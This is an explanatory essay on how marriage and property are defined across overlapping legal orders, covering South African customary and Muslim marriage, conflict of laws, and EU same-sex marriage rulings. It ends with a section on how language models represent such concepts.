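Antony (2024), in *Politics, Words, and Concepts*, shares many of Haslanger's political aims but thinks changing concepts is both impossible and unnecessary. She takes concepts to be the basic symbols in which we think, whose only function is to pick things out. To revise a concept, you would have to intend it to apply to something else, and you would need the old concept to form that intention. She also thinks Haslanger's definition of "woman" would be a poor political tool. If women are subordinate by definition, "women are subordinate" is no more a discovery than "bachelors are unmarried".

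Antony thinks people can change words, unlike concepts, because words depend on conventions. She counts the legal redefinitions of "marriage" and "rape" as real achievements. Her disagreement with the reformers is therefore smaller than it looks. She also accepts that people can acquire new concepts, and Mamin already thinks that amelioration replaces concepts rather than altering them. But Antony denies that persuading people about justice has to wait for new concepts.

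In their draft *Plain Language Politics*, Flanigan and Davis (2022) object to promoting revised definitions at all. They call the practice counterproductive, inegalitarian and disrespectful, because it favours the way educated people talk and treats everyone else as having misused their own words. They also argue that promoting a new concept is superfluous if it is close to the one people already have, and that people won't adopt it if it is too different. They think research in political psychology suggests that the attempt may backfire, since people resist ideas they associate with the other side and definitions that make them guilty of something new. They would rather argue for reform in words whose meaning both sides share, though they admit that those words may favour the status quo.

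In *What's Wrong With “Conceptual Amelioration”?*, Dror argues that ameliorators, who try to improve concepts deliberately, seldom explain plausibly how a new concept would spread in the world as it is. He also argues that debating definitions can distract from debating justice, and that conceptual change matters less to social change than ameliorators suppose. He concludes that amelioration, if people practise it at all, should serve the criticism of ideology.

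The case of marriage partly supports these critics, because in Haslanger's own account the couples came first and the wider concept followed. She replies that the choice of word still mattered. Because people already connected "marriage" with a social, a legal and a religious status, recognising a couple as socially married put pressure on the law and the churches. She thinks that calling the same couples "life partners" would at best have delayed equal rights. That is plausible, but it is counterfactual, and she offers no comparison with places that tried a separate name. Her reply also doesn't help proposals, like her definition of "woman", that don't follow an existing practice in this way.

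### What present use can and can't settle

Suppose an observer in the 1990s had recorded every wedding, court ruling and conversation about marriage in one country. From these records, the observer could identify the operative concept and see where it differed from the manifest one. The observer would also know the purposes people gave for marriage, including Haslanger's and Michigan's, but couldn't tell from the records which purpose ought to determine the concept's content. As with Dworkin's rival interpretations, two observers could make identical predictions from the records and still arrive at different target concepts.

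Both observers could still have learned a good deal from the records about which proposals stood a chance. The philosopher Mark Richard, whom Pinder quotes, doubts that people will accept a change in what a word applies to unless something in earlier usage supports it, such as a confusion that the change clears up. Earlier usage did support the wider definition of marriage. Officials were already marrying couples who would never have children, many people already described marriage in terms of love, and some same-sex couples already lived as spouses among people who treated them as such. An observer could have found all of this in the 1990s, but would also have found people saying they hoped women would one day be equal, which they could not coherently hope for if they adopted Haslanger's definition of "woman".

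## How do several versions of marriage and property operate in one place?

Couples in South Africa marry before a state marriage officer, through negotiations between their families under African customary law, or before an imam or priest, and many do more than one of these. One couple or one field can come under several sets of rules at once, and the rules affect each other, whereas the two invented valleys each had their own elders and rules.

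### Weak and strong pluralism

Lawyers call this situation legal pluralism, a term whose meaning has widened over time (Merry, 1988, *Legal Pluralism*). Scholars first used it for colonies, where Europeans had imposed their own law on top of existing law. From the late 1970s they also applied it to countries such as Britain and the United States, where factories, universities and families make their own rules.

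In 1986 the legal sociologist John Griffiths distinguished two kinds of legal pluralism. In *weak* legal pluralism, the state recognises custom but decides which customs count and for whom. It might, for example, tell its judges to apply Hindu family law to Hindus. In *strong* legal pluralism, several legal orders coexist in a group without belonging to a single system. If a parliament repealed every law that mentioned Islam, the state would stop recognising Islamic law, but strong pluralism would continue because imams would still conduct marriages.

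The anthropologist Sally Falk Moore explained in 1973 how such orders survive inside a state. She studied what she called *semi-autonomous social fields*, groups that can make and enforce rules but are also subject to rules and pressures from outside. In the New York dress industry, union contracts limited working hours, but union representatives overlooked overtime when orders came in rushes, and people kept the arrangement going with gifts and favours. Moore also studied the Chagga people of Mount Kilimanjaro, who went on getting and keeping their plots through relatives and neighbours after Tanzania's government abolished private freehold in 1963.

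Merry herself asked at what point scholars stop describing law and start describing social life. Tamanaha's *A Reconstruction of Transnational Legal Pluralism and Law’s Foundations* argues that the sociological definition of law can't avoid this problem, because customs, morals and habits all help to order a family or a club. One theorist Tamanaha criticises finds law even in the way people wait in line. Griffiths eventually agreed that the definition was too broad, and in 2006 he proposed dropping the word "law" from the theory and speaking of "normative pluralism" instead.

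Tamanaha prefers to count as law whatever people in a given place conventionally call law. This definition includes South African customary law and sharia but excludes the rules of queuing. It also makes "law" a social concept like marriage, so people can disagree about what it covers.

### Three ways to marry in South Africa

| | What makes a couple married | How the state treats the marriage |
|---|---|---|
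| Civil marriage | A marriage officer marries them before two witnesses | Full recognition |
| Customary marriage | Both consent and are old enough, and they marry according to custom | Full recognition since November 2000, even if unregistered |
| Muslim marriage | Offer and acceptance before witnesses, with a gift from husband to wife | Only piecemeal recognition until a court ruling in 2022 |

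South Africa's *Recognition of Customary Marriages Act 120 of 1998* sets the conditions for customary marriages entered into since 15 November 2000. Both spouses must be over 18 and must consent to marry each other under customary law. They must also negotiate and enter into or celebrate the marriage as customary law requires. The Act doesn't specify what customary law requires, so anyone applying the Act must also know the community's rules for marriage.

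The best-known custom is *lobolo*, the money or cattle that a husband or his family undertakes to give to his wife's family. The Act requires officials to record any lobolo the families agreed on, but doesn't list it as a condition of a valid marriage. Many lawyers think the Act's reference to customary law makes it a condition. But in 1998, advisers to the national law commission thought a marriage could be valid without payment.

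Couples have a duty to register a customary marriage, but it is valid even if they don't. In August 2026 officials urged couples to register by the 31 August deadline, though they promised to accept later applications. According to allAfrica's *Customarily Married Couples Have Until 31 August to Regularise Unregistered Unions* (2026), applicants must bring witnesses and evidence such as proof of lobolo negotiations or a ceremony. Officials were worried because relatives often deny that there was a marriage after a spouse dies. In one recent case, a husband tried to register his marriage after his wife's death, but her family objected that it was no longer valid because the couple had been living apart.

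The two sides may have been applying different rules about divorce. Traditionally, spouses and their families could end a customary marriage by agreement, often with the return of some lobolo. Under the Act, only a court can dissolve one. A couple who separated by agreement could therefore still be legally married even though both families considered them divorced.

### One marriage or two?

Many South African couples have both a customary marriage and a civil one. In *Case CCT 202/24* (2026), the Constitutional Court of South Africa decided a dispute between one such couple, known as VVC and JRM. They married under customary law in 2011 and, by default, owned everything jointly. In 2019 they signed a contract to keep their property separate, apart from a share in each other's later gains, and in 2021 they had a civil wedding. When JRM sued for divorce in 2022 and relied on the contract,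 VVC argued that it was invalid.

Under the Act, spouses in such a civil marriage own their property jointly unless they have an *antenuptial* contract, one signed before marriage, that governs "their marriage". The judges disagreed about which marriage that was. Six held that the couple had been in a single marriage since 2011, and that the civil wedding changed only the legal system that governed it. The contract, signed in 2019, therefore came eight years too late, and the couple would have needed a court's permission to divide their property. Three judges thought "their marriage" meant the civil one, so the contract came in time. They objected that the majority's reading disregarded what the spouses had agreed.

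Both groups of judges rejected the view that a civil wedding dissolves the customary marriage. Government ministers had argued for a version of that view, and an earlier court had called the coexistence of the two repugnant to civil marriage. Researchers who interviewed couples found that many saw themselves as having one marriage with customary and civil parts. The majority's ruling matches that understanding better than the older rule did.

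The Citizen's *ConCourt rules post-customary marriage antenuptial contracts are valid* describes a different outcome for another couple's two marriages. In October 2025, a Johannesburg court ruling on the divorce of a well-known DJ and an actress upheld their 2011 customary marriage and set aside their 2017 civil marriage, along with the contract they had signed before the civil wedding. Whether a civil wedding had merged with the customary marriage or been void made little difference to how the property was divided, but it would change the number of marriages an observer counted.

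### Divorced in court, married at the mosque

Suppose Amina and Yusuf married in Cape Town in 2010 before an imam who was not a state marriage officer. Their neighbours regarded them as husband and wife, but state law recognised the marriage only for some purposes. Amina could not ask a court for a divorce, but if Yusuf had died without a will, she could have inherited as his "spouse", because the Constitutional Court had held in *Daniels v Campbell* (2004) that the word covered the survivor of a monogamous Muslim marriage.

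The same court held unanimously in *Case CCT 24/21* (2022) that failing to recognise Muslim marriages discriminated unfairly against Muslim women and their children. Muslim Assembly Cape had argued that the state should recognise these marriages in their own right, as it recognises customary marriages, while an association of Muslim women had argued that the existing statutes didn't discriminate against Muslim women.

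Parliament dealt with divorce first, through the South African Government's *Divorce Amendment Act 1 of 2024* (2024). The Act, in force since 14 May 2024, added a definition of Muslim marriage to divorce law and allowed the spouses' assets to be redistributed. But when a parliamentary committee adopted the bill, its chair explained that a civil divorce would not replace an Islamic one, as Parliament of South Africa (2023) reported. If a court grants Amina a divorce but no religious authority does, she is still married under Islamic law.

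Reform of marriage itself has been slower. In *Case CCT 24/21* (2024), the Constitutional Court of South Africa gave Parliament until 27 June 2026 to correct the Marriage Act. Parliament's *Marriage Bill* (2023) would set requirements for both monogamous and polygamous marriages. It was still in committee in July 2026, according to *One word could sink it* (2026) by the religious-freedom group FOR SA. In November 2026 the law commission published a different proposal, a Protected Relationships Bill, which Kruuse welcomes in *The season is now* (2026). This bill would also cover life partners who have undertaken to support each other. In the 2022 census, more than 3.7 million people said they were living together as partners.

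Some Muslims don't want the state to recognise their marriages on its own terms. At a hearing in Knysna, reported by Parliament of South Africa (2025), participants objected that the Marriage Bill would subject divinely ordained marriages to man-made law. They were particularly concerned about a rule that a first wife must agree in writing before her husband marries again, because Islamic law gives all his marriages equal status.

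### When the orders agree: Bali

In these South African cases, people used the rules of one order to resist those of another. In Bali, officials, families and customary authorities can work together to bring about a marriage that international bodies condemn. Under Indonesian law, a marriage is valid if the couple follow the rules of their religion, and they must also register it. Since 2019 both spouses must normally be at least 19, but parents can ask a court for an exception on urgent grounds.

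Suppose a 16-year-old Hindu girl in Bali becomes pregnant. Both families want a wedding before the birth, because a child normally joins the father's family line, with its temple and ancestors, through the parents' marriage. A priest conducts the ceremony, and leaders of the customary village attend. A judge grants an exception to the minimum marriage age, and a clerk registers the marriage. Everyone involved may believe they are protecting the girl and her baby.

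The United Nations committees on the rights of the child and on discrimination against women define child marriage as any marriage in which at least one spouse is under 18. They class it as a form of forced marriage because someone so young has not given full, free and informed consent.

The village's testimony, the court file and the register all show that this girl is married, and the committees don't deny it. The disagreement is about whether she consented, and an observer who looked only at verdicts about marriage would miss it.

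Both sides of Griffiths's distinction apply here too. The state recognises religious and customary marriage, as in weak pluralism, but the families and village leaders would probably want the wedding whatever the state did, as in strong pluralism.

In South Africa, the Act also lets the minister or an authorised official permit a customary marriage involving someone under 18, or approve one afterwards. The Marriage Bill aims to curb child and forced marriages, but Ndlovu and Karimakwenda (2026), in *Marriage Bill won't stop 'ukuthwala'*, warn that a legal ban alone won't end violent *ukuthwala*, in which a man abducts a woman or girl to bring about a marriage. They argue that the norms that make it socially acceptable must also change. A stricter age limit might not stop early marriages in Bali either, because families could hold the ceremony anyway and register the marriage later.

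### Is property a bundle of rights or a right to exclude?

Many of these disputes over marriage are really about who gets a house or a piece of land. Legal philosophers disagree about what it means to own one. In his essay *Ownership* (1961), A. M. Honoré listed eleven standard features, or *incidents*, of full ownership:

- the rights to possess a thing, use it, manage it, take income from it, and sell, consume or destroy it
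- security against having it taken away
- the power to pass it on at death
- the lack of any fixed date on which these rights end
- a duty not to use it harmfully
- the risk of losing it to pay one's debts
- a claim to whatever is left when other people's lesser rights in it expire.

Honoré didn't think every owner needed all of these. A landlord who lets a house gives up possession for a time but still owns it. Lawyers who think of property this way call it a *bundle of rights*, which people can divide and recombine.

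On a rival account, property is essentially a right to exclude other people from a thing. J. E. Penner, one of its defenders, gives the example of walking through a car park. You know you mustn't drive off in any of the cars, even though you don't know who owns them or whether they are rented or borrowed. The exclusion account explains why strangers need to know so little to respect property. The bundle account describes complicated arrangements better, but critics object that it doesn't specify which rights are enough to make someone an owner.

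### One field, several holders

Customary land is a good test of the two accounts. Customary tenure covers 75% of the land in most African countries, according to a World Bank paper that Tamanaha quotes.

Suppose Thandi grows maize on a field in rural KwaZulu-Natal, in the east of South Africa. Her husband Sipho's family has farmed it for three generations. The Ingonyama Trust, whose trustee is the Zulu king, holds legal title to the land for the benefit of local communities. Sipho has just died without a will.

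| Question | Who has the right or power | Under which order |
|---|---|---|
| Whose name is on the title? | The Trust | State statute |
| Who allocates unused land? | The headman and traditional council | Custom |
| Who ploughs the field and keeps the crop? | Thandi | Custom, with protection from a state statute |
| Who grazes cattle on it after the harvest? | The neighbours | Village custom |
| Who can let it to an outsider? | Nobody alone: the Trust needs the council's written consent and must respect Thandi's rights | Custom and state statute |
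| Who inherits Sipho's rights in it? | Thandi and the children, or Sipho's brother | State statute, or an older family rule |

The bundle account describes this field easily, because different people hold different incidents, but it doesn't identify an owner. A defender of the exclusion account could say that the community owns the land as against outsiders, and that the rest of the table describes how its members share it. That fits a passing stranger's duty to keep off, but it is less helpful in Thandi's dispute with her brother-in-law.

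The brother-in-law could argue that the land should stay with the men of the family. He could also deny that Thandi was ever married to Sipho. If the couple never registered their customary marriage, she will need witnesses to the lobolo negotiations, and some of the best placed are from his family. Her claim to the field then depends partly on whether a court accepts that she was Sipho's wife.

### Official and living custom

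Lawyers distinguish *official* customary law, the version in statutes, textbooks and judgments, from *living* customary law, the rules that people actually follow. The official version can be wrong from the start. Merry describes research by Francis Snyder, a historian and lawyer, on rice farmers in the Casamance region of Senegal. Local people who knew European languages explained the farmers' law to French officials, who accepted the versions that best matched their own ideas about owning land. Snyder concluded that the colonial state had created this "customary law" rather than recorded an old one.

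South African judges have had to choose between official and living customary law. In *Bhe v Magistrate, Khayelitsha* (2004), a man died leaving two young daughters. Under the official rule, only a male relative could inherit, so the man's father claimed the home the girls lived in and planned to sell it to pay for the funeral. The Constitutional Court struck the rule down. The majority accepted that living custom was often more flexible but thought they had too little evidence of it to write a new customary rule, so they applied the general law of inheritance. Justice Ngcobo, dissenting, would have kept the customary rule and extended it to women.

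Nine years later, in *Mayelane v Ngwenyama*, the court did gather evidence of living custom. A Tsonga widow argued that her husband's second marriage was invalid because he had never told her about it. The judges asked for statements from traditional leaders, scholars and people in polygynous marriages, and the answers differed. The court concluded that custom required a husband to inform his first wife, then developed the rule so that future marriages would also need her consent.

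Courts have also relaxed customs. In *Tsambo v Sengadi* (2020), a father argued that his dead son had not married because nobody had formally handed the bride over to the son's family. The families had agreed on lobolo and celebrated together. The Supreme Court of Appeal held that a formal handover was not essential and that the couple were married, even though the father may have described his own family's custom accurately.

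Parliament changes custom too. A 1996 statute protecting informal land rights lets a community take land from someone in accordance with its customs. But the statute deems those customs to include a majority vote of the rights-holders at a properly announced meeting, even if the community has never voted that way. The marriage statute similarly takes the terms "house property" and "family property" from customary law, but gives husbands and wives in older polygynous marriages joint and equal rights over such property.

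Custom also affects how state law applies. Because the state's definition of marriage refers to custom, a community that stops requiring a ceremony can change who is married under state law without a vote in Parliament.

### Does pluralism entrench discrimination?

Critics argue that plural systems let a state promise women equality while leaving many of them under rules that deny it. Women have often had little chance to speak for themselves in customary courts. Lobolo may also make it harder for a wife to leave a marriage if her family would have to pay it back. Some women told Tracy Higgins and colleagues (2006) that the threat of repayment had influenced them when they wanted to leave, but Chuma Himonga and Elena Moore (2015) found no cases of women staying for that reason.

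Defenders of customary institutions reply that some of the worst rules come from the official version of customary law, which colonial governments helped to write. State law also put wives at a disadvantage. Until 1988, a civil marriage between two African people normally gave the wife no share in her husband's property and put her under his legal authority. Himonga has also warned that communities will ignore statutes that differ too much from what people do. Thandabantu Nhlapo, another South African legal scholar, argues that courts and legislators should support the values behind customary law even when they have to reject particular practices.

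These replies are good reasons not to abolish customary law, but weaker reasons to leave its rules alone. The daughters in *Bhe* could have lost their home while their community worked out a fairer custom. But refusing to recognise a community's marriages doesn't protect women either. It left Muslim wives without access to the divorce courts. Much depends on what comes with recognition. The Act of 1998 both recognised customary marriages and gave wives full legal capacity on an equal basis with their husbands.

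### What an observer would find

| | Records | Testimony | What could mislead the observer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil marriage | Register, property contract, divorce decree | Rarely needed | The spouses may think of it as part of an earlier customary marriage |
| Customary marriage | Lobolo letters, photographs, sometimes a certificate | Negotiators, relatives, neighbours | Many valid marriages have no certificate |
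| Muslim marriage | Mosque papers, state certificates since 2024 | Imam and witnesses | A court decree doesn't show whether there was a religious divorce |
| Balinese marriage | Court exception, civil register | Families, priest, village leaders | Agreement about the marriage hides disagreement about consent |
| Customary land | Title deed, perhaps a letter of allocation | Headman, family, neighbours | The deed doesn't show who farms the land or who expects to inherit it |

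Even a complete copy of the state's files would not list everyone the state considers married. A registration certificate is only *prima facie* proof of a customary marriage, which means it counts unless someone shows otherwise, and the lack of one doesn't prove that a couple is unmarried. Redundancy, in the sense used for the village's papers, fails because an observer can't work out the list of couples from the register alone. The observer also needs testimony, but much of it comes from relatives who stand to gain or lose property. These relatives may disagree because they follow different customs, remember different events or want the same house.

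New documents can also change the situation they seem to record. The Ingonyama Trust encouraged people who already had customary rights to their land to sign leases and pay it rent. In 2021 a court ruled that this was unlawful and ordered the Trust to refund the rent. Someone who read only the leases would have thought these people were tenants.

Published reports of the law need checking too. The Citizen reported in its headline on VVC and JRM's case that contracts signed after a customary marriage are valid, but the majority had held that the couple's contract was invalid.

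## How do courts decide which community's version governs a case?

In 1850 an Englishman, William Brook, travelled to Denmark with Emily Armitage, his late wife's sister, and married her there. Danish law allowed such a marriage, but English law did not. After both had died, English judges had to decide whether the marriage was valid, because their children's inheritance depended on it.

Unlike the South African couples, who lived under several sets of rules in one country, William and Emily came under the laws of two countries. Judges handle such cases by a method called *conflict of laws*, or *private international law*. They first decide which country's law should apply to the question, then use that law to answer it.

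### The four steps

1. Classify the question. It may be about the form of the wedding, such as whether a priest can conduct it, or about capacity, meaning whether these two people may marry each other at all.
2. Find the *connecting factor*, the fact that links a question of that class to one country. For form it is usually the place of the wedding. For capacity, English judges use each person's *domicile* (roughly, their permanent home) before the wedding, and many other countries use nationality.
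3. Apply that country's law.
4. Refuse to follow it only if the result would violate the public policy of the court's own country.

In *Brook v Brook* (1861), the House of Lords accepted the form of the Danish wedding ceremony. But it treated whether a man may marry his sister-in-law as a question of capacity, which depends on the law of the spouses' domicile. Both spouses were domiciled in England, so English law applied, the marriage was void, and the children were illegitimate.

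A court's first step, classifying the legal issue, can decide a case by itself. In 1898 a nineteen-year-old Frenchman married an Englishwoman in England without the parental consent that French law required. The marriage was defective if parental consent was a matter of capacity, which French law governed, but valid if it was a matter of form, which English law governed. A French court annulled the marriage, but in *Ogden v Ogden* (1908) the English Court of Appeal classified the French rule as one about form and held that the couple were still married.

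Courts are meant to take the fourth step only rarely. In 2006 a family in London held a wedding by telephone between their son, who had a severe intellectual disability, and a woman in Bangladesh. He could not understand what marriage was or consent to it. In *Westminster City Council v C* (2008), the Court of Appeal accepted that the marriage was valid in Bangladesh but refused to recognise it, partly on grounds of public policy. The judges could not treat his lack of consent as an ordinary difference between countries' marriage practices.

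### Married for some purposes

Judges do not always have to accept or reject a foreign marriage as a whole. English law on polygamy is the classic example.

John Hyde, an English Mormon, married in Salt Lake City in 1853 and never took a second wife. He later left the church, and his wife married another man in Utah. Hyde returned to England and sought a divorce for her adultery. In *Hyde v Hyde* (1866), the judge, later Lord Penzance, refused. He defined marriage, as Christendom understood it, as a voluntary and exclusive union of one man and one woman for life. He considered Mormon marriage a different institution because it allowed a husband more than one wife. English divorce law would treat a Mormon husband as an adulterer for taking a second wife, even though his own marriage permitted it. But Penzance limited his ruling to the remedies that spouses could seek against each other, and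 expressly left open whether the children of such unions could inherit.

*Baindail v Baindail* (1946) shows why that limit mattered. A man domiciled in India had married there by Hindu rites, under a law that then allowed polygamy. In 1939 he married an Englishwoman at a London register office. When she learned of the first wife, she asked the court to annul her own marriage. The husband relied on *Hyde* to argue that his Hindu marriage was not a marriage under English law, so he had been free to marry her. The Court of Appeal disagreed, holding that Indian law had made him a married man and that he was still one when he came to England. Lord Greene added that if the court ignored the first marriage, the Englishwoman might follow her husband to India and find him living lawfully with another wife.

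So English courts recognised such marriages for some purposes but not others. In 1939 the House of Lords allowed the son of one to succeed to his father's peerage. In 1946 an Indian marriage of this kind prevented a second marriage in England, although neither spouse could use it to get an English divorce. In *Re Sehota* (1978) a judge let a woman claim support from her late husband's estate as his wife, although another wife had also survived him. Yet in *Bibi v Chief Adjudication Officer* (1997) the Court of Appeal denied a state allowance for widowed mothers to a woman in a polygamous marriage.

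Parliament removed the bar on divorce in 1972, but a statute still made a polygamous marriage abroad void if either spouse was domiciled in England, even if neither yet had another spouse. In *Hussain v Hussain* (1982), a man domiciled in England had married in Pakistan, where husbands could take further wives. The judges held that the marriage was valid because it could never become polygamous, since English law prevented him from taking a second wife and Pakistani law prevented his wife from taking a second husband. By the same reasoning, if a woman domiciled in England married a Pakistani man in Pakistan, the marriage was void because he could take another wife. Parliament ended this difference in 1995, provided that neither spouse was already married.

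### Marriages that limp

The Englishwoman in *Ogden* had what lawyers call a *limping* marriage, one that is valid in one country and void in another. After the French annulment, her husband married someone else in France. She asked an English court for a divorce, but the judges said they had no jurisdiction, because a wife then took her husband's domicile and his was French. She then married a Mr Ogden, who later had their marriage annulled because she was still the Frenchman's wife. She was therefore married, in England only, to a man with another lawful wife in France, and she could not get a divorce in either country.

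Limping marriages can arise even when every court follows the method correctly, because countries use different connecting factors. Poland tests capacity to marry by the law of each spouse's nationality, Lithuania by the law of the place of the wedding, and Estonia by the law of the spouses' habitual residence (Vaigė 2025, *Cupriak-Trojan*). Suppose two Polish women who live in Berlin marry there. A Polish judge would apply Polish law and find the marriage void. A Lithuanian judge would apply German law because the wedding was in Germany, and an Estonian judge would do the same because the couple live there. Barring a public policy objection, both would find the marriage valid.

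### Same-sex couples who go home

The European Union has had to deal with limping marriages because its citizens have a right to move between member states. *Judgment of the Court (Grand Chamber)* (2018), a decision of the Court of Justice of the European Union that lawyers call *Coman*, concerned Adrian Coman, a Romanian and American citizen, and Robert Hamilton, an American. They married in 2010 in Brussels, where Coman was working. When they asked about moving to Romania, officials replied that Hamilton could stay for only three months because Romanian law did not recognise marriages between men.

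The EU directive on free movement gives residence rights to a citizen's "spouse". It doesn't cover people returning to their own country, but the judges applied it by analogy, reasoning that citizens might be discouraged from leaving home if they could not bring back a family they had started abroad. They noted that "spouse" is gender-neutral, and that the directive refers to the law of the country the couple are moving to for registered partners but not for spouses. Romania therefore could not use its own definition of marriage to keep Hamilton out.

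Several governments argued that marriage between a man and a woman was part of their national identity and public policy. The judges replied that a state may rely on public policy only against a genuine and sufficiently serious threat to a fundamental interest of society, and that it can't decide alone what qualifies. They found that letting Hamilton live in Romania posed no such threat, because the country remained free to define marriage for weddings held there. The judges repeatedly described the duty as recognising the marriage for the "sole purpose" of residence. Puto (2026) calls this approach cautious and incremental.

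The second case went further. Two Polish men, one of whom was also German, lived in Germany and married in Berlin in 2018. They wanted to live in Poland as a married couple and asked for a *transcription*, which copies a foreign certificate into the Polish civil register and creates a Polish record with the same force as any other. Officials refused. In November 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union held that the refusal violated the couple's freedom of movement and their right to private and family life. According to the court's press release, *Citizenship of the Union* (2025), the refusal could force the men to live as unmarried persons in their own country.

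The table lists what each ruling requires. *CJEU Case C-713/23 / Jugment* (2025), a page from the EU's fundamental rights agency (FRA), contains the wording of the second ruling.

| | *Coman* (2018) | The Polish couple (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Whose marriage | An EU citizen and a non-EU citizen of the same sex | Two citizens of the home state, of the same sex |
| Where they married | Another member state, lawfully, during the EU citizen's genuine residence there | Another member state, lawfully, while using their right to move and live there |
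| Family life | Created or strengthened in that state | Created or strengthened in that state |
| What the home state must do | Let the non-EU spouse stay for more than three months, on terms no stricter than the directive's | Recognise the marriage, and transcribe the certificate if it has no other way of recognising one |
| What it need not do | Allow same-sex weddings, or recognise the marriage for other purposes | Allow same-sex weddings, or use transcription if it has another effective procedure that treats all couples equally |

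Neither ruling covers a Polish couple who marry in New York and fly home. The second ruling also does not clearly cover two Poles who go to Berlin for a weekend to marry, since they have built no family life there. They could still bring a claim under the European Convention on Human Rights, a separate treaty.

The consequences of recognition are less clear. The press release describes a duty to recognise the couple's marital status "for the purpose of the exercise of the rights conferred by EU law", which a reluctant government could read narrowly. Vaigė reads the judgment more broadly because it drops the phrase about a sole purpose and mentions health insurance, surnames and the obligations spouses owe each other. She thinks a state can't recognise a marriage and then strip it of its ordinary consequences. The judges did not decide whether a state could downgrade the marriage to a registered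 partnership. Vaigė thinks it could, if at all, only where partnership has effects comparable to marriage.

Winning a ruling may not get a couple's marriage recognized in another country. When Vaigė wrote, more than seven years after *Coman*, Hamilton still had no right to live in Romania, where the authorities had dismissed the case on procedural grounds. Poland has moved faster. A top court ordered the first transcription in March 2026, and a government regulation in May extended the practice to the whole country. Notes From Poland's *Poland has begun paying benefits to same-sex couples who married abroad* (2026) reports that 84 couples had used the regulation by the end of August, days after it took effect. Notes From Poland's *Poland extends tax rights to same-sex couples with foreign marriages* (2026) reports that, since September, couples with a transcription can also file joint tax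 returns and are liable for each other's tax debts.

Polish institutions still disagree, however. In July 2026, three judges of the Constitutional Tribunal ruled against these marriages (Lesser 2026, *LGBTQI+ in Polen*), but the government disregarded the ruling because it considers the tribunal illegal. The tax office may now treat two men as married even though the constitutional judges do not. Some local authorities said they would not apply the regulation (Ancsy 2026, *A lengyel anyakönyvi hivatalok kötelesek bejegyezni a külföldön kötött melegházasságokat*). Prime Minister Donald Tusk also said the government's measures would not lead to adoption by same-sex couples.

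### Choosing a law without defining marriage

The method's great advantage is that judges can decide cases without settling what marriage really is. The judges in *Baindail* had to know where the husband had his domicile, what Indian law provided, and what the Englishwoman needed from the court, but they did not have to decide whether Hindu or English marriage was the true kind. An observer of the two valleys could learn both communities' rules, but not which to use in a given case. Conflict of laws provides a way to choose. It also lets a couple count as married for one legal question and not for another, which a single latent for "married" can't represent.

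But the method needs a *forum*, the court that hears the case, and that court's own law supplies every step. English judges used English ideas of form and capacity to classify the French rule on parental consent. A Polish judge uses nationality because a Polish statute prescribes it. If communities A and B each had a court, and a man from A married a woman from B, the two courts could pick different rules without either making a mistake. Someone has to decide which court hears the case, and the losing side may then object to the choice of court instead.

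Public policy reintroduces the forum's own version of marriage more openly. A judge can apply foreign law without approving of it, but only within limits set by the forum's own values. The Polish case raised the question of whose public policy counts, Poland's or the EU's. Vaigė points out that Poland's conflict rule, on its own, leads to Polish law and a void marriage, and that the European judges hardly discussed it. They asked instead whether Poland's refusal was justified under EU law, and so answered the question in the EU's favour.

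Connecting factors also lead only to the laws of countries. Mr Baindail's marriage counted because the courts of British India applied Hindu law to Hindus. If no state recognises a congregation's weddings, there is no law for a connecting factor to select, so the method would not help the widow who married only in a religious ceremony and wants a pension.

### Killing law and keeping it

In *Nomos and Narrative* (1983), the American legal scholar Robert Cover argued that any community with shared stories and commitments, such as the Amish or the Mennonites, creates its own law. He thought this always produces too much law, so state judges declare one version to be the law and use the state's force against the others. He called this role *jurispathic*, or law-killing. He thought judges could not simply give it up, but that they owed the losing community a serious commitment to the principle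 on which they overruled it. One of his examples was Bob Jones University, which lost its tax exemption because it on religious grounds forbade students to date or marry across racial lines. The US Supreme Court upheld the loss mainly by interpreting tax law, but Cover thought that both religious communities and Black Americans deserved a ruling on constitutional principle.

His description fits *Hyde* and the telephone wedding well, but it fits *Baindail* badly. The judges there annulled the English marriage because of the Indian one, and the first wife was still a wife in India. A community can also survive a judge's refusal to recognise its version, as the family in London could go on believing that their son was married. Judges can end only the community's claim to the state's help, which matters a great deal to a widow but perhaps very little to her priest.

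Paul Schiff Berman, another American legal scholar, agrees with Cover that communities other than states make law, but thinks courts can do more to preserve rival versions. Because people belong to several communities at once, in *Global Legal Pluralism* (2012) he tries to manage conflicts between those communities' norms rather than eliminate them. He recommends procedures that leave room for more than one version. A higher court can set a minimum standard and let each country decide how to meet it. A state can let a religious community govern some family matters within limits. When judges choose which law applies, they can consider which communities the parties feel attached to, as well as where they live. Judges can still override a community's norm, but Berman thinks they should explain which of their own commitments requires it.

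The ruling on the Polish couple partly follows this pattern. Poland keeps its definition for weddings in Poland and may choose how to recognise foreign ones, and the couple keep their Berlin marriage. Polish critics who think their constitution forbids any recognition would not call that a compromise. Berman accepts that some people will reject any procedure that considers their opponents' norms.

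His approach has two further difficulties. A judge who wants to respect a community's norm must decide who speaks for it, which is hard when the people consulted disagree, as they did in *Mayelane*. Weighing attachments case by case also makes results harder to predict. A couple planning to move abroad need to know before they leave whether they will still be married when they arrive. They can usually find out sooner under a fixed rule based on nationality or the place of the wedding, even if the answer is no.

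## Which versions do current AI models learn and apply?

A judge has to settle which country's law applies before deciding whether two people are married. Large language models usually answer without choosing a country's law, so the version of marriage they apply depends on their training.

Much of the research on this subject measures opinions rather than concepts. For example, *Should LLMs be WEIRD?* (2025) reports that GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, chose "never justified" when asked about a man beating his wife. Someone who gave the opposite answer could still agree with the model about which men are husbands. Testing for a difference in concepts requires cases where the facts are agreed, like that of Maria's bicycle.

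Researchers have run that kind of test on consent and ownership, but mainly to find the verdicts that models give by default. There is no comparable direct evidence on whether models hold one version of these concepts or several, can switch to a named community's version, or change people's own concepts. The evidence on those questions comes from related subjects such as etiquette, kinship terms and moral values. None of this research directly tests whom models count as married.

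### One representation or several?

If two communities share a rule, a model could learn it once or separately for each. Howe and Wingate tested an extreme case in *Language models struggle with compartmentalization* (2026). They copied a model's vocabulary up to eight times, so that "apple" had a different code number in each copy, and encoded each piece of ordinary English text with one of the copies. The models could have learned everything once, since the copies differed only in their code numbers, but they learned the copies largely separately. With eight copies, one model needed five times as many training steps to predict text as well as a model with a single vocabulary.

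A shared solution existed, since the disadvantage disappeared when Howe and Wingate started every copy of "apple" with the same internal values. But ordinary training didn't produce this solution by itself. Giving the models the same passages in two copies side by side helped surprisingly little. They learned to translate between copies almost perfectly, but in most conditions they predicted text no better than before.

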